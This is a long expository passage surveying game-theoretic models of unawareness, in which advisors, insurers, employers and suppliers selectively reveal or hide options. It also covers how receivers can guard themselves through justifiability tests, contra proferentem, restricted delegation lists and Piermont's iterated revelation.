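When participants went back to the first lottery, Ma and Schipper found no significant effect of the treatments on their willingness to take risks, whether they compared the groups with each other or looked at how each person's choices had changed. (Among the 138 participants who had chosen consistently both times, the change in the group that had not seen the lowest two chances did differ significantly from the change in the fully informed group.)

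The result surprised Ma and Schipper, who had expected an effect partly because an earlier experiment by Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov had found people more averse to risk after dealing with hidden information. Ma and Schipper suspect that participants in that experiment still thought something was hidden, because its later lotteries had only two outcomes and its earlier ones had seven.

The researchers call their result preliminary. They used only one lottery to measure willingness to take risks, and nobody could lose money. Only about 60 percent of participants made consistent choices in the last phase. The question marks also appeared to the right of the known payments, which may have led people to expect that the hidden payments were larger.

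The experiment tentatively supports Karni and Vierø's modeling assumption that learning of something new leaves a person's attitude to familiar risks unchanged. It doesn't show how much weight participants gave the hidden payments while they were hidden, because the tests compare only choices made when everyone could see all the payments. Participants also had no advisor who gained when they took the lottery, so they had less reason than a receiver would to ask why the hidden payments were the two lowest.

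## Judging whether the advisor's offer makes sense

Unlike a lottery, an advisor has motives, and a receiver can use them to check whether his offer makes sense. If a dealer offers her a car that looks sound for half the usual price, she can become suspicious without knowing what faults it might have. As far as she can tell, he is giving up money for no reason, so either he has made a mistake or she has missed something.

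An offer is justifiable if it would be the best one for the advisor to make in the world as the receiver now sees it. To check this, she needs to know what he wants and what else he could have offered, but not what she is unaware of. Because the test makes her suspicious only of particular offers, it can change what he offers, unlike discounting every recommendation by the same amount.

### Why he brought it up

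Ozbay (2007), in *Unawareness and strategic announcements in games with uncertainty*, studies an announcer who can tell a decision-maker about states of the world she hasn't thought of. Once he has spoken, she has to decide how likely the new states are. Ozbay's condition is that, given the probabilities she settles on, the announcer could not have done better by announcing less. *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, which reviews the model, states this formally. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

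Σ Q(ω)·u(ω, d(V*)) ≥ Σ Q(ω)·u(ω, d(V)), for every V contained in V*

Here V* is the set of new states he announced, V is any smaller set (possibly empty), and d(V) is what she would do after hearing V. His payoff is u, and Q(ω) is the probability she gives to state ω after hearing V*.

In the game based on Ozbay's that Heifetz and colleagues use, both players want the same thing, and the decision-maker will choose "left" unless the announcer brings up a second state. With some invented payoffs, which both players receive, the choice looks like this:

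| Choice | Original state | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 |
| Middle | 6 | 8 |

"Middle" is better if the new state has a probability of at least one third. Suppose the decision maker hears about this state, puts its probability at one half and switches to "middle". In her view, speaking earned the announcer 7 on average and silence would have earned him 5, so his announcement makes sense. But it would also meet the condition if she put the probability at 10 percent and stayed with "left", because silence would not have earned him more. Ozbay therefore adds a refinement in which the decision maker assumes that an announcer who raises something new wants to change her choice, so she must put the probability at one third or more.

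A friendly announcer may stay silent because of this inference. If the new state really has a 10 percent chance, "left" is worth 9 and "middle" only 6.2. Mentioning the new state would make her switch to "middle" and lower both their average payoffs by 2.8, so he says nothing. A doctor might leave out a very rare side effect for the same reason.

In Francetich and Schipper's procurement model, the government also draws conclusions from a contractor's decision to speak and revises its view of his own costs before making him an offer.

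### An insurer who mentions a disaster

*Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory* (Filiz-Ozbay, 2011) applies the test to insurance. In the example, a customer owns something worth 1,000 that is certain to be damaged. The damage has a 99 percent chance of costing 100 and a 1 percent chance of costing 900, but the customer has thought only of the 100. If the policy covers only the damage she has thought of, she will pay 100 for it and the insurer will make an average profit of 1.

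Suppose the insurer mentions the larger damage and offers to cover both for 895.96. She can't learn from the policy how likely the larger damage is. If she concludes that its probability is 99 percent, she is willing to pay, because she dislikes risk. The insurer then makes an average profit of 787.96, since his payments really average only 108.

Filiz-Ozbay's weaker requirement is that, in the customer's view, the insurer should not expect to lose money. This offer meets it, because she thinks he will pay out 892 on average and keep 3.96. The stricter requirement compares the offer with what he could have earned by telling her less. She is willing to buy because she believes the larger damage is very likely. But if it were, he could have sold her the small policy for 100 and would almost never have had to pay. She calculates that this would have earned him 99 instead of 3.96, so she can't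 explain why he told her about the larger damage.

The stricter requirement removes this equilibrium but still allows a very bad deal. With the same numbers, the highest premium that meets the requirement and that she would pay is 775, which she accepts if she puts the chance of the larger damage at 75 percent. This premium is about seven times what the cover costs the insurer.

In Filiz-Ozbay's model, preparing for the worst makes a customer easier to exploit. She judges each policy by the most pessimistic probabilities that fit it. A single insurer then either tells her nothing new or tells her about just one costly kind of damage. He does best to choose a rare kind, because she treats it as very likely and pays accordingly.

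An insurer's offer can also fail the test when he tells the customer everything. In another of Filiz-Ozbay's examples, the good is worth 10 and the damage is either 8.79 or 9, but the customer has thought only of 8.79. Learning about the 9 hardly changes what she will pay for full cover. If the insurer had kept quiet, he could have charged her 8.79 and paid nothing whenever the damage was 9. Whatever probability she gives to the larger damage, keeping quiet looks more profitable for him than selling any policy she would buy that mentions both. No complete policy therefore passes the test, although one that leaves out the larger damage does.

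### An offer that is too generous

*Solution Concepts of Principal-Agent Models with Unawareness of Actions* (Chen and Zhao, 2013) studies contracts that leave out something one party can do after signing. The other party unknowingly makes a default assumption about that action. For example, an employee who has never thought about late payment takes for granted that her salary will arrive on time.

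In their main example, a university is recruiting an assistant professor from elsewhere. It can offer her a standard tenure-track contract, which has to include campus housing, or a new kind of contract as an untenured associate professor, which lets the university withdraw the housing. Housing matters a lot in cities as expensive as Hong Kong and Singapore. The candidate hasn't thought of this possibility and assumes that housing is included.

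| Outcome | University | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard contract | 1 | 1 |
| New contract, housing provided (what she expects) | 0 | 2 |
| New contract, housing withdrawn (what happens) | 2 | 0 |

She can also get 1 by turning the university down. If she takes the new contract at face value, she compares 2 with 1, signs, and gets 0.

A more careful candidate also considers the university's side of the deal. As far as she can tell, it gets 0 from the new contract and would get 1 from the standard one, so the offer is not justifiable. She still has no idea that the housing is at risk, but she assumes that a trap would leave her with the worst possible payoff, 0, so she refuses. The university foresees this and offers the standard contract, which gives each of them 1.

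Chen and Zhao assume that the person receiving the offer knows how bad the worst outcome could be, but it is enough for her to believe that a trap would leave her worse off than turning the offer down.

She may also wonder whether someone at the university has simply made a mistake. Suppose she thinks an unjustifiable offer is a trap with probability r and a mistake otherwise. If it is a mistake, she expects to get the 2 that the contract seems to promise. She accepts if:

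r·0 + (1 − r)·2 ≥ 1, which means r ≤ 1/2

Face value and outright refusal are the extreme cases, with r at 0 and 1. In the model, a rational university makes the new offer only as a trap, so r describes the candidate's opinion and not her actual risk. At an r of 0.4, she expects 1.2 from the new contract, signs it and gets 0. At 0.6, she would refuse it, so the university offers the standard contract and she gets 1. The university can therefore exploit her only if she thinks traps are no more common than mistakes. (Chen and Zhao remark at one point that a higher r helps the university, but their own cutoff implies the opposite.)

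Unlike e, the weight that a receiver might give to unknown drawbacks in general, r matters only when an offer looks odd. In Chen and Zhao's interpretation, the candidate starts out certain that she knows the whole game and that the university is competent, and only an unjustifiable offer makes her doubt one or the other.

A strange offer may be a trap or a mistake, but the university might also have an honest reason that the candidate hasn't thought of, such as a donor who pays for posts with the new title. If she knows that her picture is incomplete, she should allow for this, because a good offer can look as strange to her as a trap.

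### Checking for a trap before signing

Chen and Zhao then let the candidate investigate an odd offer before she decides. She chooses c, the chance of finding the trap if there is one, at a cost of c²/2. If she finds it, she turns the university down and gets 1. Her expected payoff is:

r·c·1 + r·(1 − c)·0 + (1 − r)·2 − c²/2

This is highest when c equals r, so she searches harder when she thinks a trap is more likely. Being able to search also makes her more willing to consider strange offers. She now considers them if r is at most 2 − √2 (about 0.59), rather than at most 0.5.

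This might seem to expose her to more traps, but the university also has to consider what happens if she finds one. It then loses her and gets δ, which is negative. It sets a trap only if:

2(1 − r) + δ·r ≥ 1, which means r ≤ 1/(2 − δ)

Since δ is negative, this limit is always below 1/2. If δ is −1, the limit is one third:

| Candidate's r | If she cannot search | If she can search |
|---|---|---|
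| 0.2 | The university traps her | It tries to, and she finds the trap 20% of the time |
| 0.4 | The university traps her | It offers the standard contract |
| 0.6 | It offers the standard contract | It offers the standard contract |

When r is 0.4, the candidate is safe because the university expects her to look. When r is 0.2, she looks too little to deter the university, and it succeeds four times out of five.

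Her caution changes what the university offers, but she doesn't find out what she was missing. When the university falls back on the standard contract, it has no reason to tell her that it could have withdrawn the housing, and her next employer may mislead her with the same omission.

### Offers that pass the test

The candidate can detect the university's trap because the offer is too generous. Suppose the university could also cut her salary under the new contract, lowering her payoff by 1 and raising its own by 1. As she sees it, the contract then gives each of them 1, just as the standard one does. Chen and Zhao's definitions count ties as acceptable, so the offer is justifiable and she is willing to sign. When the university withdraws the housing, it gets 3 and she gets −1. She therefore avoids the generous trap but accepts one that is worse for her, because its terms look normal.

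Chen and Zhao avoid another problem by assuming that the university must provide housing under the standard contract. They note that if the university could secretly withdraw housing under that contract too, a trap could appear in every case. The candidate would see an ordinary offer that served the university's interests in the usual way, and nothing about it would seem to need explaining.

Most selective advice is of this kind. In the earlier example, the receiver's safe option is worth 50 and the recommended option looks worth 70. If the advisor earns a commission on the recommended option, she knows exactly why he recommends it. It pays him and, as far as she can see, it is good for her. His recommendation is justifiable whether or not the option has the drawback that makes it worth 0.

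An advisor who reveals nothing passes automatically, because Ozbay's condition compares his announcement only with announcing less. *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* reports Ozbay's result that there is always an equilibrium in which the announcer says nothing. Filiz-Ozbay shows that some equilibrium always passes her stricter test while leaving the customer unaware of some kinds of damage. An advisor who speaks selectively can also pass, as Auster and Pavoni found in their model of delegated choice.

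The receiver can therefore catch an advisor who tempts her with something he would not rationally give away, or who brings up a subject he should have wanted to avoid. A careful advisor works out how the offer will look to her and adjusts it so that it seems rational for him to make. To do this, he needs to know what she is aware of, and these models assume he does. If he misjudges her awareness, he may offer something that she recognizes as too generous to make sense.

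### Searching when nothing looks wrong

If an ordinary-looking offer can hide a trap, the receiver might want to investigate every offer. Jean Tirole's *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (2009) studies a buyer and a seller who are about to agree on a familiar design that may turn out to be unsuitable. The buyer knows there may be a better design, but she can't identify it without thinking hard. As Chen and Zhao point out, both parties in Tirole's model understand the game, so the contract is always justifiable, yet the buyer still spends effort looking for what is missing. She stops only if the seller points out the better design himself.

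The buyer may spend too much on searching, because part of what she gains is the seller's loss. Suppose she is ordering a building, and there is a 20 percent chance that the design is wrong. If she finds out after signing, fixing it costs 10 in extra work, and the builder can charge her another 30 because she can no longer go elsewhere. Finding the problem before she signs saves her 40, but saves her and the builder only 10 in total.

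If a search is certain to reveal any problem, it is worth 8 on average to the buyer and 2 to the buyer and builder together. Suppose it costs 5. The buyer comes out 3 ahead by paying for it, but the builder loses 6 in extra charges he would have collected, so together they are 3 worse off. Searching is still reasonable for the buyer, since nobody else will protect her from the extra charges, but both would be better off with a cheap way of ruling those charges out beforehand.

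The recruitment example is more extreme. The university's and the candidate's payoffs add up to 2 in all three outcomes, so the trap only moves money from one to the other. The candidate's effort can change how they divide the 2 but can't increase it, and if she finds a trap and leaves, they lose some of it. Chen and Zhao call such effort wasteful and suggest that a benevolent third party might do better by controlling the flow of information.

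### Reading unclear terms against the drafter

A court can act as a third party once the missing item is known. But Filiz-Ozbay explains that insurance customers who feel deceived have trouble using the law on concealment, because someone has to prove that the insurer left the gap on purpose, which requires evidence of what the insurer was thinking when writing the policy.

Another legal rule, *contra proferentem*, avoids this problem. When a contract term is unclear, the court adopts the reading that is worse for the party who wrote it. Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung, whose logic lets a person reason about objects she cannot name, used their model to justify this rule when the drafter is aware of more than the other party. A customer who knows that she may be missing something can't tell which cases an unclear phrase will cover, and the drafter may have chosen the phrase with those cases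 in mind.

Suppose a home insurance policy covers "storm damage", and the customer has never thought about storms pushing sewage up through the drains. The policy is worth 100 to her if unclear cases are covered and 60 if they aren't, and the premium is 80. If courts resolved unclear cases in the insurer's favor, a wary customer would value the policy at 60 and refuse it, even if the insurer intended to pay such claims. Under the rule against the drafter, she can value it at 100 and buy it without knowing what the unclear cases are.

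The rule also gives the insurer a reason to disclose the risks he won't cover. If he doesn't want to pay for sewage damage, he has to exclude it by name, so the buyer learns about it before she signs. Her suspicion alone cannot give him this reason, because she would have to know which omission to punish while she is still deciding. The court rules after the drains have overflowed, when everyone can name the problem, and the insurer knows this when he drafts the policy.

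But the rule covers only unclear terms. An insurer can add a clause excluding everything that the policy doesn't specify. Filiz-Ozbay observes that a customer who thinks she knows every kind of damage will ignore this clause, because she thinks it excludes nothing. A customer who is aware of her unawareness would at least realize that the clause puts the unknown risks on her. The rule also may not help the professor who loses her housing, because her contract doesn't mention housing, and in Chen and Zhao's model the courts enforce only what the parties wrote down.

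## Limiting what the advisor may do

A receiver can also limit in advance what her advisor may do, whereas a court that reads a policy against its drafter acts only after something has gone wrong. An investor can give her broker a list of funds he may buy, and a company can give its purchasing manager a list of approved suppliers. But a receiver can list only what she has heard of, so the advisor influences the list by choosing what to mention.

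Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, add this problem to a standard model of delegation. The game has four steps:

1. The advisor tells the receiver about any actions he wants her to know of.
2. She chooses the delegation set, which is the list of actions she permits, from those she is now aware of.
3. He learns the state of the world, which determines how good each action is, and picks an action from her list.
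4. Both get their payoffs. Neither pays the other anything.

The receiver delegates because the advisor will know more than she does when the time comes to act. He speaks before he learns the state, so she can't infer anything about it from what he reveals.

In the simplest version, the state is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Actions lie on a scale that extends below 0 and above 1. The scale might measure how risky a fund is. The advisor's favorite action equals the state, and the receiver's is lower by a fixed amount b, the advisor's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen action and their own favorite. The figures below are calculated from this version with b = 0.2.

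### Why the advisor hides the middle of the range

A receiver who knows every action sets a cap of 1 − 2b, or 0.6, and lets the advisor choose any action up to it. When the state is above 0.6, he wants a higher action than the cap allows, so he picks 0.6. Those states average 0.8, so her favorite action in them averages 0.6. That average is the best single action for her across those states.

Now suppose she has never heard of 0.6 or anything near it. The advisor can reveal every action up to 0.434 and every action from 0.766 upward, and keep quiet about those in between. She would like to stop him at 0.6, but she has to choose between stopping him at 0.434 and also letting him use 0.766. Both are 0.166 away from 0.6, so on average they are equally bad for her in the states above 0.6. Auster and Pavoni assume that she settles a tie in the advisor's favor, so she permits 0.766. (If he revealed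 an action slightly below 0.766 as well, she would strictly prefer to include that one.)

The advisor gives up the actions between 0.434 and 0.6, which he would have used in middling states. This costs him little, because 0.434 or 0.766 is never far from what he wants there. In return, he gets a higher action in every state above 0.6, where the cap would have held him back most. Widening the gap helps him until the two effects balance. If Δ is the distance from 0.6 to either edge of the gap, this happens when:

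Δ²/2 = 0.08 − 0.4·Δ, which means Δ = 0.4(√2 − 1), or about 0.166

| | What the advisor may choose | Receiver's expected loss | Advisor's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows every action | 0 to 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| He hides the middle | 0 to 0.434, and 0.766 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| She ignores him and picks 0.3 herself | 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.123 |

Hiding the middle cuts the advisor's loss by about two thirds and raises hers by about a quarter. She still does far better than if she ignored him, because the best she can do without knowing the state is 0.3.

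How much he can hide depends on what she already knows. If she has heard of 0.5, the widest gap he can leave is from 0.5 to 0.7, and her loss is 0.032. If she has heard of 0.6, he reveals everything, because she will never permit anything higher and he may as well have every action below it. Knowing about 0.6 therefore protects her completely, even if she doesn't suspect that any other action is missing.

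The advisor doesn't need to know exactly which actions she has heard of. A working paper with the same title, *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2021), shows that he hides something whenever he thinks she might not know the action at the cap. If she does know it, he loses almost nothing by leaving a small gap.

Many real investors have gaps of this kind. The working paper cites surveys of Italian households from the 1990s in which only about half of potential investors had heard of mutual funds or corporate bonds. In a companion study, Auster and Pavoni collected reports from about 1,400 Italian retail investors. Those who knew less about finance said that advisors offered them fewer products, and they considered those products more extreme. This fits the model, but it isn't strong evidence that advisors were hiding anything. A well-meaning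 advisor might also show a beginner fewer products, and a beginner might find ordinary products extreme.

### Whether suspicion changes her list

According to the 2021 working paper, it makes no difference whether the receiver in this model suspects that other actions exist. She can't put an action she has never heard of on her list, so suspecting that such actions exist doesn't change her expected payoff or the problem she has to solve.

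This conclusion assumes that she permits actions by name and can do nothing else about the missing ones. Under that assumption, she also gets no unpleasant surprises, because she understands every action on her list and correctly predicts how the advisor will use it. She loses only because better actions are missing from the list. She also can't tell from his behavior that he is being selective, since, as Auster and Pavoni point out in their January 2021 draft, what he reveals always counts as justifiable. They add that awareness of unawareness would matter if she could search for new actions or consult other advisors.

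The published article no longer makes the claim in its main text. Instead, it discusses several other terms that a receiver who suspects that something is missing might put in the contract.

One way to limit the advisor is to give him a list of forbidden actions. A receiver who thinks she knows every action sees no difference between permitting some and forbidding the rest. But if she only forbids, the advisor may take any action she hasn't heard of, so he has no reason to tell her about any. In the example, an advisor with complete freedom would take his favorite action every time, and she would lose only 0.04. But she can count on this only because his bias is the same for every action. With actions she knows nothing about, she can't rule out a much larger loss.

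So her suspicion does give her a reason to write the safer kind of list. The claim that suspicion makes no difference applies to a receiver who already uses that kind.

She could also try to permit missing actions by describing them. If the scale measures risk and she understands it, she could allow "any fund with a risk score up to 0.6", and her loss would fall to 0.029 even if she didn't know what the funds were. Auster and Pavoni caution that this may help or hurt her, depending on details she is unaware of. For example, a fund with an allowed risk score might lock up her money for ten years.

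By contrast, a receiver who can name every action but doesn't know which ones are available permits everything up to her cap, and the advisor can use whichever of those actions exist. He may still be able to raise the cap by leaving her unsure what is available near it, but he can't leave a hole in her list, because the hole comes from her being unable to refer to the missing actions.

The receiver may have another defense, which is not among Auster and Pavoni's results. When the advisor has hidden the middle actions, she loses 0.036 whether or not she permits 0.766. Refusing it therefore leaves her no worse off, but it raises his loss from 0.007 to 0.060. Suppose she announces at the start that she will never permit an action beyond a gap in what she has heard of, and he believes her. He then does best to reveal everything and accept the cap of 0.6, and her loss falls to 0.029. To use this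 rule, she must be able to see the gap, and if the market really has no funds of medium risk, the rule may make her turn down a useful fund beyond it.

A list of permitted actions also protects her only from actions she hasn't heard of. The receiver who chooses between a safe option worth 50 and one that looks worth 70 has heard of both options. If she permits the second, the list doesn't protect her from its hidden drawback.

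### Leaving room for later proposals

The published article itself suggests a clause that lets the advisor propose a new action after he has learned the state. The receiver can accept it or hold him to the original list. She doesn't have to describe anything in advance, and he can't use an unfamiliar action without her consent.

When he proposes an action, she works out what the proposal implies about the state. Suppose her list contains every action up to 0.434 and also 0.766, and he proposes 0.55. She concludes that he prefers 0.55 to every action on the list, so the state is between about 0.49 and 0.66. Her average loss over those states is 0.033 if she accepts and 0.045 if she refuses, so she accepts. Auster and Pavoni show that she accepts a new action only if she would have put it on the list had she known about it, and that there is an equilibrium in which she accepts all such actions.

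She is sometimes wrong to accept. If the state is 0.55, the advisor would otherwise have used 0.434, which is closer to what she wants. She is right to accept a proposal of 0.65 when the state is 0.65, because he would otherwise have used 0.766. Still, the clause lowers her expected loss from 0.036 to 0.033 if the advisor has hidden the same actions as before.

But the clause also changes what the advisor hides. He would otherwise keep the gap moderate, because he would lose the actions inside it. Since the clause lets him propose those actions later, when he needs them, he opens the widest gap that her knowledge allows. This raises the highest action she is willing to permit.

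| Distance from 0.6 to the nearest action she already knows | Her loss without the clause | Her loss with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| 0.17 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| 0.24 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 0.40 | 0.036 | 0.040 |

The clause helps her if she already knows an action whose distance from her ideal cap is at most about 1.21 times the bias, and hurts her otherwise. In the last row, the advisor ends up with complete freedom. So the clause works worst for the receivers who have the most reason to suspect that something is missing. Piermont's employer delayed a revelation in much the same way by leaving part of a contract blank so that he could mention a task later, though that delay didn't hurt the worker.

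### When a receiver learns more because she imagines less

The clause works because the receiver draws only a rough conclusion from each proposal. The 2021 working paper applies this idea to cheap talk, where she makes no commitment. The advisor learns the state and recommends an action, and the receiver then does whatever seems best to her.

In Crawford and Sobel's standard theory (1982), a biased advisor can't pass on everything he knows. If he always recommended his favorite action, the receiver would work out the state and choose something lower. He would then exaggerate, and she would stop believing him, so only vague messages can be credible. With a bias of 0.2, the most she can learn is whether the state is above or below 0.1. Her expected loss is 0.061 and his is 0.101.

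Now suppose that she has heard of only one action, 0.3, and thinks of others only when he recommends them. Auster and Pavoni show that there is an equilibrium in which he recommends his exact favorite over a whole range of states and she accepts. With these numbers, the range runs from 0 to 0.9:

| | Receiver's expected loss | Advisor's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| She knows every action | 0.061 | 0.101 |
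| She knows only 0.3 | 0.038 | 0.0003 |

Suppose the state is 0.5 and he recommends 0.5. As far as she can tell, he was choosing between 0.3 and 0.5, so she concludes only that the state is above 0.4. States above 0.4 average 0.7, so her own favorite action averages 0.5, and she accepts. It doesn't occur to her that he would have recommended 0.45 or 0.55 if the state had been slightly different. Someone who knew all the actions would realize this, conclude that the state was exactly 0.5, and choose 0.3.

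Auster and Pavoni give two reasons why her limited awareness helps. She draws only rough conclusions, so the advisor can be precise without revealing more than he wants to. And she can't respond to a recommendation with an action she has never heard of, so her ignorance works like a promise not to take advantage of what he tells her. Economists already knew that such promises improve communication, but a receiver who knows every action still ends up choosing among a limited number of them. In their model, her action can rise smoothly with the state.

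She does worse than she could in some states, including 0.5, where 0.3 would have been perfect for her. She gains in others, such as 0.8, where she accepts 0.8. She would have preferred 0.6, but 0.8 is still better for her than 0.3. Overall, both she and the advisor are better off.

Awareness of unawareness could undermine this equilibrium, which requires the receiver to reason as if the new action were the only one the advisor could have added. Suppose she suspects instead that he knows many unfamiliar actions and has picked the one that suits him exactly. When he recommends 0.5, she infers that the state is about 0.5 and stays with 0.3. If he expects this, he starts to exaggerate, and communication is no longer precise. The clause for later proposals may have the same problem. A receiver adds it because she suspects there are actions she hasn't heard of, but in the model she forgets that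 there might be others when a proposal arrives. Auster and Pavoni don't work out what happens if she remembers.

### Unknown states instead of unknown actions

In these examples, the receiver is unaware of actions but knows every state. Lei and Zhao (2021), in *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, study the reverse case. An investor knows every investment but is unaware of some states, and a financial expert decides which of those states to mention before the investor writes her list.

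The expert reveals every state only if the investor already knows a wide range of them. Otherwise he reveals some or none. In their model, she wants a higher action than he does, so she bars some low ones. The examples below use a bias of 0.2 again, with true states from 0 to 1:

| States she has thought of | What he reveals | Actions she then bars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.8 | All the others | Between −0.4 and 0.4 |
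| 0.1 to 0.3 | Those from 0 to 0.1 | Between −0.35 and 0.35 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | Nothing | Between 0.45 and 0.95 |

If the investor in the first row heard nothing new, she would bar everything between −0.1 and 0.7. The expert would find this very restrictive, so he tells her about the lower states, and she moves the barred range down to where it affects him less. The investor in the last row thinks she knows almost exactly what will happen, so she sees little need to restrict him, and he tells her nothing more. Lei and Zhao conclude that investors who have thought of fewer states tend to delegate more, which gives the expert a stronger reason to keep them unaware.

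The investor in the last row permits every action below 0.45. She wants none of them, but she sees no harm in permitting them because the expert would rather use 0.95 in any state she has thought of. But if the state turns out to be 0.2, he uses 0.2, when she would have wanted 0.4. Her expected squared-distance loss is about 0.050, compared with 0.029 if he had told her everything.

Lei and Zhao also consider an investor who permits only the actions she expects the expert to use. The investor who has thought of states from 0.7 to 0.8 then permits a single action, 0.95, which would suit the expert badly in most of the states he knows about. To get her to permit more actions, he has to tell her about those states. Under this rule, he reveals everything as long as his bias is below about 0.315, whatever she knew at the start. With a larger bias, he may again reveal only some states or none.

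An investor who believes she has thought of every state has no reason to prefer a shorter list of permitted actions, because she thinks the expert would never use the extra ones. If she suspects that there are other states, she has a good reason to leave out any action she can't see a use for, and she can do this without knowing which states are missing. The short list also gives the expert a reason to speak up, since it hurts him if he keeps quiet and he can get her to lengthen it by telling her what she has missed.

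Her suspicion works here because the expert wants more freedom and needs her to understand why he should have it. An expert who would gain nothing from a longer list of permitted actions has no such reason to speak.

### Suppliers with costs the buyer has not thought of

A buyer can also limit her supplier by offering him a choice of contracts, each with its own quantity and payment. In Francetich and Schipper's procurement model, the supplier tells the buyer about high costs she has overlooked but not about low ones.

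An invented example with a single unit and one price shows why. The unit is worth 6 to the buyer, and she thinks the supplier's cost is equally likely to be 1 or 2. She offers 2, which any supplier she can imagine will accept. A supplier with a cost of 3 can't accept this, so he tells her that costs of 3 exist. If she then considers all three costs equally likely, her best offer is 3, which earns her 3 for certain, whereas offering 2 would earn her 4 two times out of three. Suppliers with costs of 1 and 2 also get the higher price, so they are just as willing to tell her.

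A supplier who mentions a higher cost tells the buyer only that such costs exist, not that he has one, and in this example every supplier would mention it. With three possible costs, Francetich and Schipper find that all suppliers want the buyer to know about the highest one. With more than three, some of the cheaper suppliers may prefer to keep quiet. Once the buyer learns about higher costs, she may concentrate on suppliers who have them and stop offering a contract designed for a cheap one. The cheap supplier then has to take a contract meant for someone else, which may be worse for him.

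Now suppose the unit is worth 4.5, and the buyer has thought of costs of 2 and 3 but not 1. She offers 3, which earns her 1.5. If she knew about the cost of 1 and considered all three equally likely, she would offer 2 and earn 2.5 two times out of three, or about 1.67 on average. Telling her about the cost of 1 would therefore lower the price for every supplier, so none of them does.

A suspicious buyer is better placed than the investor with a gap in her list of funds, because the buyer can offer a price of 2 even though she has never thought of a cost of 1. If she believes there is more than a 20 percent chance that the supplier's cost is lower than any she has in mind, and otherwise considers the two known costs equally likely, 2 is her better offer. A general suspicion is enough, as long as she knows that the cost she is missing would be a lower one. Her suspicion doesn't make the supplier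 any more open, though, and if his cost is really 3, her lower offer loses her the deal.

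## What can be added to skepticism: promises to the advisor and rival advisors

An advisor who would lose by speaking keeps quiet, however suspicious the receiver is. The receiver can promise the advisor that he won't lose by speaking, or she can consult another advisor who gains when the truth comes out. She can do either without naming what she is missing.

Piermont works out what such a promise can achieve. In his procedure, called iterated revelation, the receiver and the advisor take turns:

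1. The receiver commits to the best choice she can currently describe.
2. The advisor either reveals something new or stops. If he stops, she carries out the current choice.
3. If he reveals something, she proposes a new choice, which may use what he has just told her. If he accepts, it becomes the current choice and they go back to step 2. If he refuses, she carries out the old one.

The advisor's veto guarantees him at least what he would have got by saying nothing more. In Auster and Pavoni's clause for later proposals, the receiver held the veto instead. The promise concerns only a choice the receiver already understands, so she can put it in a contract without knowing what the advisor might reveal.

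In *Eliciting Awareness* (Piermont 2023), an earlier version of the paper, the advisor chooses at the end from all the plans she has proposed, and she cannot withdraw any of them. The abstract of the 2025 version accordingly refers to a shortlist.

### The investor and her broker

In the earlier example with assets A, B and C, the investor chooses B, which gives her 3 on average and the broker 2. He doesn't tell her that exchange rates matter, because if she were free to act on the news, she would get 5 and he would get 1.

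Suppose she first commits to B. When he mentions exchange rates, she has to propose a plan that gives him at least 2, or he will refuse it.

| Plan | Investor | Broker | Would he accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B at either rate | 3 | 2 | It is the current choice |
| A if favorable, B if not | 5 | 1 | No |
| C if favorable, B if not | 4 | 3 | Yes |

The last plan is the best one for her that he will accept. Both of them do better than with B alone, so he tells her about exchange rates. (The paper's text names a different plan, A if favorable and C if not, but by its own payoff table that plan would give each of them only 2.)

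An investor who had known about exchange rates all along would get 5. With the promise, she gets 4, and the broker gets 3 instead of 1. Piermont calls the broker's gain an awareness rent, because he earns it by controlling what she becomes aware of.

In this example, the promise doesn't make her worse off if the broker has nothing to reveal, because she would have chosen B anyway. She doesn't need to know how likely it is that something is missing, since a vague suspicion is enough reason to make the promise. An investor who thinks nothing is missing sees no reason to make it.

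### Why the advisor reveals things in stages

The rounds matter because an advisor can earn more by revealing what he knows gradually. Suppose the investor has also never heard of asset B. She commits to A, which gives her 2 and the broker nothing.

| What the broker reveals | Investor | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 |
| Asset B and exchange rates together | 5 | 1 |
| Asset B only | 3 | 2 |
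| Asset B, then exchange rates | 4 | 3 |

If he reveals everything at once, his veto guarantees him only the 0 he was getting from A, so she can choose her favorite plan. If he reveals B first, he gets 2 from B, and his veto forces her to leave him at least that much when he later mentions exchange rates.

With only one round, the advisor would reveal B and stop. The second round gives him a reason to continue. Another of Piermont's examples has three states and four actions. If the advisor reveals everything at once, he gets 4/3 and the receiver gets 3. If he first reveals only how to tell one state from the other two, he ends up with 2 and she gets 8/3.

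### What the promise guarantees

A more aware advisor can always pose as a less aware one, and nobody can prove that he is holding back. Under any scheme that relies on voluntary disclosure, he must therefore do at least as well as he would by posing. Piermont proves that iterated revelation can produce every pattern of outcomes that meets this condition, and that no scheme can produce one that violates it.

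In this sense, the commitment is both necessary and sufficient for full revelation. If the receiver can't credibly make it, she can't guarantee full revelation from every advisor she might face, including those who would lose by speaking freely. A particular advisor may still volunteer something that benefits him, as the broker did with asset B when there was no promise.

The theorem also allows ties. Suppose the known option gives both the decision maker and the advisor 0, and the advisor knows of another that would give her 1 and him 0. He gains nothing by either mentioning or hiding it. Piermont shows that she can be sure of the outcome only if the advisor strictly gains whenever a revelation changes what she does.

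### Choosing as if nothing more will come

The receiver still has to decide what to commit to in each round, and she may want to start with something the advisor dislikes. If the investor who knows all three assets commits to A instead of B, the broker gets 0 unless he speaks. If he knows about exchange rates, he tells her and accepts a payoff of 1, and she gets 5 instead of 4. If he has nothing to tell, she is left with A and gets 2 instead of 3. With only these two possibilities, starting with A gives her more on average if she thinks he is more likely than not to know about exchange rates.

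Piermont considers a receiver who can't estimate this chance and wants the best guarantee, whatever the advisor knows. She does best to choose in each round as if the advisor had nothing further to reveal. Piermont calls this myopic optimality, and the 2025 abstract uses the term "greedy strategies". She never has to accept a plan that is worse for her than the current one, so the worst that can happen is that the advisor reveals nothing more. She therefore gets the best guarantee by making the current plan as good as she can.

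The worst-case rule made the receiver refuse everything when she could set no lower limit on the unknown. Here the current plan sets that limit, so the rule gives her a usable answer.

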